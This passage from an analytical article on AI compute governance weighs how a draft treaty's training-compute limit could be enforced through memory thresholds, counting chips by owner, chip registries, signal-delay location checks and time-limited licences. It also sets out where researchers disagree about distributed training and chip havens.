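| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 GB | 20 |
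| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 |

The rule would therefore most affect old Nvidia chips and Chinese chips, both of which a violator might find easier to get than new H100s.

Rahman estimates that the largest model an unregistered site could hold would shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would then have to overtrain the smaller model or split a larger one between sites. Rahman expects a developer to need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more, or about $46 million instead of $31 million.

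The new rule would hinder medium-sized runs, from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for which A100s or GH200s are the cheapest option. It would not affect Rahman's cheapest way to break the treaty's 10²⁴ limit, which uses two sites of 16 H100s, each site with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory. The simulated runs with 2,880 and 4,706 sites also use H100s and would be unaffected. A developer could reduce the rule's effect by keeping the optimiser's running averages in the server's ordinary memory, which the rule does not count.

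The burden on others would be small. Typical research workstations have four to eight chips, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. One passage in Rahman's paper says only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would need registering, but it describes these as usually having 17 or more chips. Seventeen H100s have 1,360 gigabytes, so the intended figure is evidently 1,280.

The memory limit is worth adopting because it imposes little burden and removes the advantage of older chips. It cannot enforce the treaty's training limit, and a haven that ignores registration would ignore this rule too.

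### Adding up all the chips under one owner

A rule could instead count all the chips that one person, company or agency controls across all sites. The 34-site run in Rahman's simulations would then count as one holding of 544 H100-equivalents, and the 625-site run as one of about 9,850. Inspectors would only have to show who controlled the chips, which they could do from purchase records, leases and company registers. They would not have to prove that the chips were working together.

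The reporting threshold could be based on the training limit. Performing 10²⁴ FLOP in a year takes about 32 H100s under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, or about 80 if the chips use 16-bit numbers and run at 40% of their rated speed. Requiring owners of more than 32 H100-equivalents to report their holdings would cover almost anyone able to break the limit alone within a year. It would also cover many universities, hospitals and ordinary companies, so it would make sense to require only a declaration from smaller owners and reserve close monitoring for larger holdings.

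Counting by owner suits the frontier, where there are only about a dozen companies to watch, according to what Heim and Pilz told Transformer. A threshold of 32 chips would mean watching a very large number of owners.

Ownership rules also need to cover people who rent chips and people who use others to hide their ownership. Ansari describes "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud company verifies who ultimately owns a customer's business, who runs it and what the chips are for. The 2023 US order set a partial precedent by requiring identity checks on foreign customers. The checks work less well against a network like the one that trained Covenant-72B, in which more than 70 participants supplied their own machines and none owned enough chips to matter under such rules. A law would have to treat the organisation that combined their work as the operator of all the chips, but a fully decentralised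 network might have no such organisation.

A haven's government can put chips in the names of ministries, universities and friendly companies, and would not report them to the coalition in any case. Counting chips by owner is still useful there for sanctions, because it gives exporters a reason to treat orders from apparently separate buyers in the haven as one order.

### Registries

A chip registry gives every AI chip an identity and records each sale, move and disposal. It needs no new hardware, so it can include chips already sold if their owners report them. The draft treaty would require members to submit a register of their clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not pass off working chips as scrap.

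New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. The draft would track each chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored facility. Sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial.

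Registries are particularly useful against distributed training because, as Rahman points out, a split run needs more chips than a single-site run. But a developer can mix registered chips with old unregistered ones, since methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can run on a mix of hardware. If a chip is smuggled, a registry can show that it is missing and who had it last, but not where it went. Ansari cites research that uses customs data to trace chips through intermediary countries. Investigators can already do this, and it gives a coalition some information even about a haven that reports nothing.

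### Checking location by signal delay

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. If the exchange takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

distance = speed of light × t ÷ 2.

If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal can't travel there and back faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the realistic limit is nearer 1,000 km. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but a chip 5,000 km from the server cannot reply in 10 milliseconds.

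According to Ansari, a study by Brass and Aarne concluded that this would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already have a protected processing area that could hold the key and sign the replies, so the check might work on many chips already in use if their owners installed the necessary software. Rahman warns that chips without suitable firmware cannot be upgraded.

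Rahman also argues that location checks on enough chips would rule out hidden distributed training, because the authorities could track down the sites. Signal delay alone is too imprecise to find them. One extra millisecond in the exchange corresponds to about 100 km of fibre, so the check can show which country or region a chip is in but not which building. It would be good at revealing that chips sold to one country had moved to another, but finding 34 small sites within a permitted country would take other evidence.

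A haven can disconnect its smuggled chips so that they never reply. Rahman notes that a large number of chips failing to reply would be a warning. The coalition would then know roughly how many chips it had lost and could better judge how large a run the haven could attempt, but this would not stop the haven from using them.

### Time-limited licences

A digital licence stored on a chip can stop the chip from working properly after someone has diverted it. The licence allows a certain amount or period of use, and a regulator must renew it. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired slows to 1% of its normal speed. Another design puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, and each of them must authorise continued operation. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

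Licences would make smuggling much less rewarding. If a haven obtained 10,000 licensed H100s and the licences expired after six months, slowing the chips to 1% of their normal speed, it would be left with the computing speed of about 100 H100s. It could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten months if it could use the slowed chips together efficiently, so a complete shutdown would be safer.

But today's AI chips do not have such licences, and Ansari rates them as still needing research and development. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful than Rahman about existing hardware. They think that once governance features had been developed, engineers could retrofit them in one to two years, but only if the coalition was already tracking the chips. That condition excludes a haven's chips, because nobody could make the haven hand them over for modification.

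Licences also let whoever issues them disable another country's computers, and Ansari expects many states to reject this. Some proposals would require a majority of governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. The fixed set, which limits fast communication to an approved group of chips, has the same problem as licences with hardware already sold.

### What old, smuggled and home-made chips escape

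| Control | Chips already sold in member countries | Chips already in a haven | Chips smuggled in later | Chips the haven makes itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Works if owners report | Records of past sales give an estimate | Shows what is missing and who had it last | No effect |
| Location check | Works on some, with new software | The haven can refuse to take part | Shows that chips have moved or gone silent | No effect |
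| Licence | Needs a retrofit, if one is possible | No effect | Disables chips built with it | No effect |

Old chips become less of a problem for the coalition over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last only a few years, so a haven that cannot buy replacements will gradually lose capacity. But a training run of a hundred days, or even two years, could finish well before the chips wear out.

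None of the controls in the table cover chips that a country makes itself, so the coalition has to withhold the machines used to make them. The draft treaty is stricter about these machines than about chips. Even a sale between two members would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Few countries could make competitive AI chips without imported equipment. China already makes some notable AI chips, which is one reason the draft depends on China being a leading member.

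### Where the experts disagree

Writers on compute governance disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Epoch AI thinks projects on the public internet will not match the largest companies this decade, while Rahman finds that a hidden run can exceed legal thresholds. Both can be right, since a frontier-scale run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 3,000 times the draft treaty's limit. If a treaty held everyone else to that limit, a network far behind today's frontier could produce the strongest new model in the world. Epoch AI accepts that rules enforced through large data centres will miss some models trained over the internet.

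Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls on chips remain effective because low-communication training does not reduce the compute a model needs. Rahman's results support this, since nearly all of the simulated runs need more compute than a single site would. The two papers differ on how dangerous the chips already in circulation are. Kryś and colleagues are mainly concerned with who leads in AI, and a company with vast numbers of chips will stay ahead of one with a few hundred. A few dozen chips, however, are enough to exceed an absolute limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and export controls cannot recall chips already in circulation.

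The compute needed for a given level of ability also falls over time. Rahman uses an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, in about two years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. If a treaty slowed progress to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, that would take nearly six years. A coalition therefore has to be able to lower its thresholds. In an emergency, the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council must approve the change. The EU can also revise its threshold, but the Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

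Rahman believes that the enforcement gap is growing but that chip registries, memory limits, whistleblowers and inspections can together close it. This depends on how many chips the registries cover and whether the host government cooperates. It is reasonable to hope that these measures would work against a private developer in a member country. For a determined state, Rahman claims only that they would expose a secret programme, which would not help against a haven that trains openly.

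Mueller's objection that nobody can realistically govern all distributed computing depends on how much training people can do without specialised AI chips. The volunteer network Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Running at its peak speed with no losses, it could have performed 10²⁴ FLOP in five days but would have needed 39 years for 3 × 10²⁷. Training would probably be slower, because Kryś and colleagues caution that it is very different from the work Folding@home did. Mueller's objection is therefore a weak argument against controlling frontier training, though a much stronger one against setting a very low compute limit.

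The draft treaty gives Mueller some support. It would restrict sales to non-members of all chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, whether or not they were designed for AI. A coalition that sets a lower training limit has to control more of general computing.

Reinforcement learning could change the balance between these views. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI when he spoke to Transformer, cautioned that it was not yet well understood. If most of a training run becomes generating answers, rules based on large sites or fast links will cover less of the run. Counting chips would still be useful because generating answers also requires chips.
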